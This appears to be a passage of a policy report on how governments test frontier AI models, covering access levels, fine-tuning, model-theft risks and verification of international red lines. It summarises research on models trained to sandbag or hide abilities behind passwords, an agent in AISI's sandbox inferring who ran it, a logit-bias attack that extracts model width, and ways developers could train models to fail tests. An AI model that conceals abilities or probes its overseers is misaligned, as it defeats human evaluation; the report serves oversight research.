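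Z.ai reports about 8.70 points for GLM-5.3 and CAISI about 9.8, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task while the Japanese institute allowed one. GLM-5.2's score has also varied, from 17.5% and then 21% in Japan to 21.4% in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. Differences of a few points between governments' results therefore mean little, even when they test the same public model on the same public benchmark.

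A developer's engineers would probably have spotted the Japanese fault quickly, which is one disadvantage of testing a model without the developer's cooperation. CAISI's habit of first reproducing the developer's published scores is an easy safeguard. A first score of 0.61, compared with Z.ai's own 8.70, would have been an obvious warning.

### What fine-tuning adds

CAISI's reports do not show how much a government gains by modifying a model as well as prompting it. The best evidence comes from research on open models, and the gain varies widely.

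OpenAI did the most thorough test of this kind on its own model, gpt-oss, before releasing the weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, to learn what a skilled attacker could do with the weights once they were public (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges.

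Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI already rated below its "High" danger level in both subjects. Fine-tuning therefore did not raise gpt-oss to "High", though it may have been slightly better at biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI's researchers had far more training expertise than most attackers, which makes their negative result more convincing. A government that ran the same experiment with less skill and got a low score would have weaker evidence. OpenAI's result also applies only to the training methods available at the time. Since nobody can recall published weights, an attacker can try again with better methods years later.

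*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), by Che, Casper and colleagues, studies "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The researchers attacked unlearned models with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning could undo even the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. A tester who had only asked questions could have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone rather than hard to reach.

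Che and colleagues also found that attacks on the model itself helped predict how well new prompt-based attacks would work, and usually gave a conservative estimate. A tester with little time can therefore use a few hours of fine-tuning to roughly estimate how much future jailbreaks could get out of the model.

Moonshot's newest open model would be a natural subject for such a test. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Any government can now download the weights and measure how much training it takes to restore the higher score, but none seems to have published an attempt.

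In both of these studies the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the problem harder in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Some models had an ordinary password lock, and others had a new kind the researchers developed, which was harder to break.

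On multiple-choice questions, clever prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering (changing the model's activations directly) did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models with the harder lock.

Deeper access is therefore not always more useful. Steering needs white-box access, yet it did worse here than prompting, which any customer can do. Fine-tuning did best, and fine-tuning on the tester's own data needs only what this report calls grey-box access. A developer could offer it on its own servers without handing over the weights.

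### Catching a model that fails on purpose

In the password experiments, the researchers knew that every model was hiding something, but a government tester wouldn't know this. AISI and its research partners tried this more realistic situation in a game between two teams, which Taylor, Black and colleagues describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

One team fine-tuned five models and taught some of them to underperform in certain conditions. The other team could not reliably identify which ones were underperforming. Reading the models' answers didn't work, because the first team had taught the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Probes of the models' activations were more promising, but other behaviour that the first team had trained into the models could make simple probes give wrong results.

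Fine-tuning was again the most effective tool. Training on one correct worked example of the test task restored the full performance of the models that were holding back. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so when a score rises after fine-tuning, the tester can't be sure whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the training.

If the government wants to know what an attacker could get out of the weights, the higher score is the right measure, wherever the ability came from. But if it suspects that a model concealed an ability, or that a developer trained it to do so, the higher score is only a reason to investigate further.

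The table compares the experiments.

| What the researchers tested | Result with weaker access | Result with more access | Did the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned models (Che and colleagues) | Dangerous knowledge could seem to be gone | Fine-tuning brought it back within 16 steps | Yes |
| Hidden coding ability, harder lock (Hofstätter and colleagues) | Prompting failed | Steering failed, fine-tuning worked | Yes, but only with fine-tuning |
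| Hidden multiple-choice ability (Hofstätter and colleagues) | Prompting recovered it | Steering failed | No |
| Deliberate underperformance (Taylor and colleagues) | The models passed for weaker ones | Fine-tuning restored full scores | Yes for ability, not reliably for concealment |
| Worst-case ability of gpt-oss (Wallace and colleagues) | Below OpenAI's "High" level | Still weaker than o3 after fine-tuning | No |

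Fine-tuning mattered most when something was holding back an ability the model already had, and less when the model wasn't good enough. A tester can't tell which case applies before trying fine-tuning.

Researchers had deliberately altered all of these models except gpt-oss, and a model that learned to hide an ability during ordinary training might be harder or easier to expose. Fine-tuning also requires correct examples, or at least a way to recognise success, which is much harder to arrange for an ability that no human expert has than for a chemistry question with a known answer.

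AISI expects the effect on its own results to be small. It made no special effort to get the most out of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. That's plausible for hacking, since V4 Pro refused only occasionally and retrying a few times got around the refusals. AISI doesn't make the same claim about other subjects.

### The models this route can't reach

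A test of published weights comes too late to affect the decision to publish them. AISI points out that developers of open models permanently lose the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. A government that finds something alarming can warn hospitals and software companies, but it can't ask for a delay. If Z.ai had invited outside testers during the two weeks when it held back GLM-5.3, they could have reported while the company could still decide not to publish the weights. There is no sign that it invited a foreign government.

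Size is becoming an obstacle too. Kimi announced K3.1 Pro as a "3T"-class model, meaning it has roughly three trillion weights. At one byte each, holding the weights alone would take at least 22 of the H200 processors that CAISI used for GLM-5.2. Fine-tuning the whole model would take several times as much memory. CAISI and AISI can afford that, but institutes in many smaller countries would have to rent time on a copy hosted by someone else.

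The main limit on this kind of testing is that developers choose which models' weights to publish. The strongest American models are all closed, so China's government can download gpt-oss but not Claude Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. American and British testers have been able to download some of China's best models, which were open. On AISI's hacking tests, the leading open models in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

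That luck may not last. In mid-November Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max, which it claims rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the weights. Bloomberg reported the launch as a response to the American companies. A foreign government can test Qwen4-Max as a customer, but Alibaba can then log its questions, filter the answers and close the account. The government has to ask Alibaba for any deeper access.

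## What the cases share, and why deeper access is refused

Government testers have usually been able to query the models they tested, and several have received versions without safeguards. None of the public accounts confirms that a government fine-tuned a closed model or held its weights before release.

In the table, "stated" means that a developer, a tester or a legal text confirms the point, and "reported" means that only the press does. "Unknown" means that the answer isn't clear from public accounts of the case. "Stated" or "reported" on its own means that the tester had that kind of access.

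| Case | API access | Unsafeguarded variant | Reasoning or inside information | Fine-tuning | Weights | Time | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early British tests, 2023–24 (AISI) | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reported: refused | Unknown | Reported: voluntary promise |
| Claude 3 Sonnet nuclear test, 2024, after release (US) | Reported | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reported: about seven months by November | Stated: partnership |
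| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 (AISI, CAISI) | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: "a limited period" | Stated: voluntary |
| o1, 2024 (AISI, CAISI) | Stated | Stated: some safeguards missing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: voluntary |
| OpenAI's safeguards, 2025 (AISI) | Stated | Stated | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: several months | Stated: voluntary |
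| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 (CAISI) | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: voluntary |
| Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 (AISI, CAISI) | Stated | Stated | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: voluntary |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 (AISI) | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: a week or less | Stated: voluntary |
| Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot, 2025 (AISI) | Stated | Unknown | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: voluntary |
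| CAISI's agreements, 2026 | Stated | Stated: often | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: voluntary |
| US testing framework, 2026 | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: up to 30 days | Stated: voluntary, under an executive order |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 (AISI) | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: voluntary |
| Claude Mythos 5, July 2026, after release (AISI) | Stated | Stated | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stated: voluntary |
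| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026, before release (AISI) | Reported: none | Reported: none | Reported: none | Reported: none | Reported: none | Reported: none | Reported: withheld at White House request |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026, after release (ENISA) | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reported: voluntary |
| EU Article 92, no known use | Stated | Unknown | Stated | Unknown | Stated | Unknown | Stated: compulsory |
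| China's filing tests | Stated | Stated: not required | Stated: documents | Unknown | Stated: not required | Unknown | Stated: compulsory |
| GLM-5.2, 2026, after release (CAISI) | Stated: not used | Stated: not tested | Stated | Unknown whether used | Stated: public download | Stated: no limit | Stated: none needed |

The gaps in the time column are the hardest to justify, because knowing how long a test lasted would not help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

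### The record on fine-tuning and weights

The record on fine-tuning consists mainly of plans and requests. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed secure methods for fine-tuning among the tools the institute might develop. In October 2024, UK AISI wrote that testers need access to a fine-tuning API. It also said it was already using fine-tuning to bring out models' abilities, but didn't name the models.

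Those could have been open models, or closed models already on sale. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that many developers' APIs let users fine-tune, but researchers often couldn't get base models, the versions that exist before a developer trains them to follow instructions and refuse requests. The fine-tuning offered to customers is a poor substitute for what AISI requested, because it is available only once the model is on sale and the developer can reject training data that looks dangerous. A tester who wants to know how much a model could help with a biological weapon may need to train it on such data.

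UK AISI studies fine-tuning on open models, which it can do without anyone's permission. In October 2026 it reported that filtering the training data of open models that work with proteins was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning could sometimes undo it.

The record contains one refusal to share model weights and one unclear case. TIME reported that the companies turned down Britain's request for weights in 2023. In the unclear case, a top-secret American test of Claude 3 Sonnet on nuclear topics, the model probably ran on government-approved computers, but officials may not have been allowed to open the files containing its weights. The model was already on sale, so even a full copy would not have given officials access before release.

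This doesn't prove that no government has had deeper access. UK AISI says it can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and CAISI's agreements allow for classified tests. A developer may also have mentioned such access in one of the long safety reports released with new models.

It is also unclear how often developers have refused. AISI's article doesn't say how companies responded to its request for fine-tuning, and the companies' accounts of the tests don't explain why a developer would withhold it. The reasons below therefore come mostly from researchers who have studied outside testing, some with help from the companies.

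### Theft and leaks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied the security risks in detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The study drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project. The study rates how much each kind of access would help an attacker, and the table shows some of these ratings.

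| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they considered private testers rather than government regulators. A government body may have better security than a small company, but it probably also attracts more interest from foreign spies.

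The "high" rating for tampering seems too severe for fine-tuning. The fear is that someone could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls, which would affect everyone who used the model afterwards. But a fine-tuning service produces a separate copy of the model, which would reach the public only if the developer released it.

The argument against handing over weights is much stronger. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. None of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe was a leak from a government tester, but that is only mildly reassuring, because governments don't seem to have held the weights of any closed model.

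A tester's own systems can also give away information. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A developer that shares trade secrets with a tester has to consider leaks like this as well as deliberate theft.

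### How output scores reveal a model's width

Seemingly harmless numbers from a model can expose a trade secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the hidden width of several commercial models through their public APIs. The hidden width is the number of values in the internal state from which a model computes its next token. Developers often keep it secret, partly because it helps outsiders estimate the model's total size.

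In its last step, a model multiplies this internal state by a fixed grid of weights to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The state may contain a few thousand numbers and the vocabulary about 100,000 tokens, so the scores contain much less independent information than 100,000 unrelated numbers would.

Take a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. If its internal state is (*a*, *b*), let the four scores be *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. Three prompts might give these results:

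| Prompt | Internal state (hidden from the attacker) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the four columns of scores. The third row is the second row minus the first, and the scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two rows. Four scores could vary in four independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the attacker knows the width is 2.

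In general, let **W** be the grid of weights, with one row per token and *h* columns, where *h* is the width. If the columns of **H** are the internal states for *n* prompts, the scores are **Q** = **WH**. The rank of **Q**, its number of independent columns, can't exceed *h*, and in practice it reaches *h* once the attacker has enough prompts.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of the others. The researchers instead looked for the point at which additional independent components suddenly became tiny. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method estimated the width as 2,047 from slightly more than 2,048 full sets of scores.

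Commercial APIs didn't return scores for every token. OpenAI's gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token. They subtracted the bias to recover the original differences between the scores, then repeated this for other tokens.

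| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct. These models are long obsolete, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them.

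The attack is a reason to be careful with output probabilities, but a weak reason to refuse them to a government. It recovers only the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to others. In a model with three trillion weights, a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that layer would hold a billion weights, or about 0.03% of the total.

All the attacks also relied on the bias setting, so a developer could block them by switching it off and still show a tester the probabilities. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings might leak similar information. A tester who received the raw score of every token could find the model's width almost immediately.

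Charnock and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, that a tester with access to activations and gradients could reconstruct parameters or even weights. The earlier research they cite doesn't show that a tester could rebuild a modern language model this way through a controlled interface. As Carlini and colleagues describe it, one of the attacks copied a network with only two layers, and another recovered a private final layer on top of a model that was already public. Better attacks may exist by now.

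Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, is a more practical way to copy abilities, and any customer can try it with ordinary queries. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether their attack threatens developers more than distillation already does.

### Misuse, staff time and release dates

A model without safeguards could help a malicious tester, or a thief with a tester's password. Charnock and colleagues give the example of someone using a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Developers have already accepted this risk in several cases. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied helpful-only models in 2025, and Anthropic later gave approved partners the less protected Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme also offers more permissive models to vetted security researchers.

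Fine-tuning could make a model more dangerous. UK AISI acknowledges that testers may produce systems riskier than the ones they received, which then need better protection. A helpful-only model fine-tuned on weapons research could be the most dangerous version of that model. But if it stays on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict who uses it and delete it after the test.

Staff time is a more practical obstacle. Engineers have to build interfaces for fine-tuning the model or reading its activations, and security staff have to monitor their use. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have few people with the right experience, and they may be busy. They recommend appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and following common standards, so the two sides have less to negotiate each time. AISI saves some time by designing its experiments, reviewing them and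 drafting the report before it starts work on the model.

Launch dates put pressure on both developers and testers. About twelve weeks separated Claude Fable 5 from Fable 5.1, and the 20 working days in the EU's code would take up a third of that. This wouldn't necessarily delay the launch by four weeks, because outside tests can overlap with the developer's own final work. AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model that closely resembles the one to be released, but it says the definition of "similar" is still an open question.

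Launch dates explain why tests are short better than they explain why the tests are shallow. AISI spent months testing OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, which would have left time for some fine-tuning.

### Measures in use and measures proposed

Developers and testers already use some protections, and researchers have proposed others that would make deeper access safer.

| Measure | Main risk it reduces | Status with government testers |
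|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model on the developer's servers | Theft of weights | In use |
| Interfaces for fine-tuning and activations | Theft of weights | Proposed |
| Work at the developer's offices | Leaks of documents and internals | Proposed |
| Secure hardware | Theft of weights, exposure of test questions | Proposed |
| Restricted teams, code names and security tests | Leaks from the tester | In use at AISI |
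| Confidentiality terms | Loss of trade secrets | In use, mostly unpublished |
| Accounts that expire and duties to delete data | Access or data that outlasts the test | Proposed, actual use unknown |

A controlled interface keeps the weights with the developer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends limiting the flow of data so that an intruder can't easily copy a large amount.

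If a developer let only one gigabyte leave its servers each day, a thief would need more than eight years to copy a model with three trillion weights, which take up 3,000 gigabytes at one byte each. The limit would hardly affect someone reading the model's answers, since a gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens of text at four bytes each.

Raw activations are much larger. In a model with 100 layers and a width of 10,000, storing one set of activations per layer at two bytes per number takes about two megabytes per token. The daily limit would cover 500 tokens, or roughly a page of text. A tester would do better to run the analysis on the developer's servers and take away only the results. This requires more work from the developer, but it protects the weights and still allows white-box tests.

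Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations because the developer keeps full control over sensitive material. They thought such evaluations were not feasible in 2025, mainly because states might see foreign evaluators as intruders or spies. That objection hardly applies when a government tests a company in its own country. Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited version in which only some team members see the most sensitive information, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Working on site puts the tester at a disadvantage because the developer controls the building and the machines and may be able to watch the tests.

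A trusted execution environment is a shielded area of a computer that even its operator can't look into. It could hide the weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. Tlaie and Farrell thought it the most promising technical way to protect such inputs, but didn't know whether it could handle models with billions of weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still wanted privacy tools of this kind to become more efficient on large computations. They also noted that secure enclaves required all parties to be online at the same time.

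Vetting and internal security need no new technology. AISI gives each group of staff access only to what that group needs, keeps lists of each group's members, and uses code names for companies and tests. It regularly has specialists try to break into its systems, and in July 2026 it described using leading AI models to look for configuration errors in its research platform. Hurel and colleagues propose adding a security assessment before a tester gets access, accounts that expire automatically, and an obligation to delete data.

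Contracts can deter a leak but can't undo one, so they protect documents better than weights. A broad nondisclosure clause might also stop a tester from warning the public about a danger. Tlaie and Farrell caution that legal protections shouldn't come at the expense of whistleblowers.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The comparison supports access to documents and controlled fine-tuning. It is less convincing for weights, because an auditor doesn't normally receive a working copy of the company's most valuable product. But a government that can't have a copy loses some of its ability to test without the developer's knowledge or control, and secure hardware would restore only part of that independence.

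Brundage and colleagues also call for early trials of deeper auditing methods with developers, researchers and governments. An older closed model would be a good place to start because testing it wouldn't delay a launch, its trade secrets have lost some of their value, and the developer may already have a fine-tuning service for it. The tester could run the same tests for dangerous abilities on the helpful-only version before and after fine-tuning, then publish the change in scores without revealing the training data.

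## What the record implies for testing between rival governments

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no AI model may be able to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid by itself. To enforce this red line, or agreed limit, each country would need evidence about the other's models. The record of testing at home and among allies gives some reason to doubt that they could get it. The argument runs as follows:

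1. To check a red line on a dangerous ability, testers have to find out roughly the most that a determined user could get a model to do.
2. They can't do that without deep access, such as a version without safeguards and permission to fine-tune it.
3. Friendly governments have received only part of this access.
4. Countries trust rivals less than allies, so a rival's testers would receive even less.

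The conclusion is probably right for now. But the argument applies to only one kind of red line, and it rests on the assumption that a rival government could never get more access than companies have volunteered to friendly governments.

### Red lines on use and on ability

Many rules about AI restrict how people use a model rather than what it is able to do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 90 prohibitions that address a use, 24 that address an ability and 13 that address an outcome. The international debate on red lines is mostly about abilities. Under such red lines, developers would have to show before release that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability. The count leaves out the two largest AI powers, so it's only indirect evidence of what they might agree on.

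The only AI limit that President Trump and President Xi Jinping are known to have agreed on also concerns how AI is used. After they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both had accepted that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No test of a model could show whether an army obeys that rule. An inspector would need to know how the army gives its orders, which may be guarded even more closely than a model's weights.

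Testers need to look for the worst case to show that a model complies with a red line on ability, but they can sometimes show a breach without doing so. If the limit is 50% on some test and a rival's testers get 60% through an ordinary API, they have found a breach. Weak access can catch a careless or flagrant violator this way, but it isn't enough when a model scores below the limit and the testers can't tell why.

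Deep access would not fully solve this problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects tests under an international agreement to include fine-tuning and other elicitation, but warns that nobody can currently establish an upper bound on an AI system's abilities. If an agreement required proof that a model lacks an ability, no government could supply it, even for its own country's models. Negotiators could instead agree on a fixed amount of testing effort. For example, a model might comply if it stayed below an agreed capability limit after four weeks of tests on a helpful-only version, including fine-tuning on an agreed set of examples.

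They could also combine a test with a rule about training. The same paper describes a possible agreement under which code makes up no more than 5% of a model's training data and the finished model scores below a threshold on tests of AI research. A model trained on little code is less likely to be hiding strong programming skills, so the training rule would make a low score easier to believe. But inspectors would have to check the training data, which developers also keep secret.

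### What a rival would gain from each kind of access

Even ordinary queries are enough to distil a model. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies alleged that the companies had bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers and sent requests by several routes to get around access restrictions (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew.

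China rejected the charge. Its foreign ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

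The two governments are partly arguing about different points. Distillation can be common practice and still violate a company's terms of use, which is what the agencies allege. For testing between rivals, the suspicion matters as much as whether the charge is true. If American officials believe Beijing tolerated distillation by private companies, they will expect a Chinese government tester to pass its transcripts to those companies.

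The risk of distillation is a weak reason to refuse queries to a model already on sale, since any customer can collect its answers. The risk is greater with an unreleased model, or with the full written reasoning that developers often hide. Developers could limit the number of queries, but some tests need a great many. For example, ten attempts at AISI's simulated takeover of a company network could use a billion tokens, though much of that may be text the model reads rather than writes. A limit strict enough to prevent distillation might also rule out this kind of test.

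A rival government that was given an unsafeguarded variant of a model to test could also use it for hacking. If the model were as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5.1 and the rival had it for 20 working days, the rival could spend part of that time looking for flaws in real software. It would still know about any flaws it had found after the developer ended its access. Restricting the model to simulated targets would help only a little, because testers could copy real software into the simulation. If the test took place before release, the rival would also have the model before most defenders did.

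A rival allowed to fine-tune a model could make it more dangerous and learn how little training that takes, and would keep that knowledge even if the developer deleted the altered version. Access to activations and internal documents adds the risk that Hurel and colleagues call "capability reconstruction", in which an adversary learns enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one. The attack by Carlini and colleagues showed that even output scores can reveal something about a model's design.

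*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Because the weights are the model itself, giving China the weights of the best American model would immediately erase most of that lead, although China would still need enough chips to run the model for many users.

| Access | What a rival could keep | What the developer could do about it |
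|---|---|---|
| Queries to a public model | Answers to train on | Limit queries, though other customers could still collect answers |
| Queries to an unreleased model, with full reasoning | Better training material and early knowledge of the model's abilities | Limit queries or shorten the test |
| Unsafeguarded variant | Attack code and newly found software flaws | Watch the tests and restrict the targets |
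| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Knowledge of how to bring out dangerous abilities | Delete the altered version |
| Activations and gradients | Clues to the model's design | Let only the results of an analysis leave the servers |
| Copy of the weights | The model | Almost nothing |

The two countries face unequal risks. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, so American testers already have them, and China would give up little by opening those models to official tests. It would give up much more by opening a closed model such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

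### What the testers would give away

Government testers also keep some information secret. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, said it kept the details of its methods confidential because people who knew them might manipulate the tests, though it has since described several tests in detail. The American hacking benchmark is classified. The White House order that created it lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, but doesn't mention foreign governments.

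A test on a rival's servers could expose these methods. If the developer can read the prompts, it can train the model to refuse those tasks or to do them badly. It can also use any good elicitation technique to improve its own models' performance. And it learns what worries the other government. A question about a weak point in a particular kind of power station, for example, suggests that the testers know about the weak point or fear that others do.

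The problem is worst for the classified questions that American officials use to test models on nuclear weapons. The officials could hardly send those questions to a server in Hangzhou. Fine-tuning would reveal more than asking questions, because the testers would have to upload examples of the dangerous work they wanted the model to learn.

British testers accepted a promise in 2023 that their questions would not be logged, but a rival government would have little reason to. Without relying on such a promise, it could keep its questions secret only by running the model on its own computers, for which it would need the weights. The two countries' needs for secrecy therefore conflict, because the developer can protect the model only by keeping the test where it can see the questions. Secure hardware could in principle hide both the questions and the model, but each country would have to trust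 whoever made the chips.

Testers could also use each set of questions only once and make it public after the test. Before the test, they would publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone could later compare the released file with the fingerprint to check that the testers hadn't changed the questions to suit the result. But testers would need a new set for every model, and good hacking tasks take a long time to write.

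### A dispute over a 50% limit

Domestic testing has rarely had to produce a verdict that somebody else must accept. The AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that it did not aim to declare any system safe, and that it did not guarantee the accuracy of the feedback it gave developers. Testing against a red line has to meet a stricter standard, because a government that accuses another of crossing the line has to convince the accused government, or at least everyone else.

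Suppose the country where a developer is based (the host) and a rival country agree that no model may be able to complete 50% or more of a set of 100 hacking tasks. The rival's testers query the developer's new model through its API, and it completes 35%. The host's testers use a version without safeguards, and it completes 55%.

Both results can be correct. If the model can do 55% of the tasks and its safeguards block 36% of them regardless of difficulty, it would score about 35% (0.55 × 0.64) through the API.

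With a score of 35%, the rival can't prove a breach or be confident that the model complies. If the rival counted 36 refusals, the model might be able to do anywhere from 35 to 71 tasks, and the limit is near the middle of that range. The rival could assume that the refused tasks were as hard as the others, which gives 35 out of 64, or 55%. That happens to be right in this example, but the host could reject the assumption.

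The host's score looks more decisive, but the host may keep it secret and cite the rival's own score of 35% as evidence that the model complies.

If the 55% score leaked, the host could argue that the agreement covers the model people can use, and that the unsafeguarded variant never leaves the developer's servers. It could also attribute the score to luck, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would score 55 or more on 100 such tasks about 18% of the time. On 270 tasks, such a model would score 55% or more only about 5% of the time. The rival couldn't settle the dispute by repeating the test, because it has never had the unsafeguarded variant.

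A government is more likely to announce that its model complies than that it doesn't. If the host had reported 45% on the unsafeguarded variant, the rival could not have checked that figure either.

Better drafting would remove some of these arguments. The agreement could specify the version of the model, the number of tasks, the budget and whether testers may fine-tune the model. It would also need to fix the number of attempts at each task, because on the public hacking challenges of 2024, OpenAI's o1 would have stayed within a 40% limit with one attempt and exceeded it with ten.

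If an agreement required testing the variant without safeguards on at least 270 tasks, a score of 55% would be a breach, but the rival government would still have to trust the host's report of the score.

The two countries might accept a simple test that triggers a deeper one. For example, any score above 25% through the API could entitle the rival to a supervised test of a version without safeguards. The model in the example would trigger the deeper test, but the same model with safeguards that blocked 95% of the tasks would score only about 3% and would not. The trigger would work best on poorly safeguarded models, which are the most dangerous in the hands of ordinary users but not necessarily in the hands of a government that can switch the safeguards off.

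### Could a government order its companies to open up?

The limits on testers from friendly governments mostly result from bargaining rather than technical constraints. Many developers already sell fine-tuning to customers, and EU rules let the European Commission request model weights. Governments could therefore get more access than developers have volunteered if they insisted.

Deeper access would still not be easy to arrange. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to check and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical ones do. American policy currently works against such access. The June executive order made it policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", and ten days later the government banned all foreigners from two Anthropic models.

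Both governments have considerable power over their own developers, as that ban and China's compulsory reviews show. If Washington and Beijing signed an agreement that required deep access, they could probably make their companies comply.

A government that can order a company to cooperate with testers can also order it to cheat. A government testing a domestic company's model usually wants to know the truth, but when a rival government does the testing, the company and its own government may both want the model to pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore assumes that countries might spend billions of dollars to get around the checks.

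Cheating on an API test would cost much less than that. The developer could connect the rival's testers to a weaker model or train the real one to underperform on dangerous tasks. Testers could compare a public model's answers with those that ordinary customers get, but they couldn't do this for an unreleased model. A government could also leave its most capable model undeclared, and no amount of access to the declared models would reveal it.

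Secret models are a more serious obstacle than the companies' reluctance to share. Testers learn only about the models they can access, so an agreement would also need a way to find secret ones, such as monitoring large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an analysis that found it possible to detect data centres with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia processor used for AI. It adds that this rests on a single study and that active concealment makes the estimates very uncertain. It doesn't work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

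### Why rivals sometimes get more access than allies

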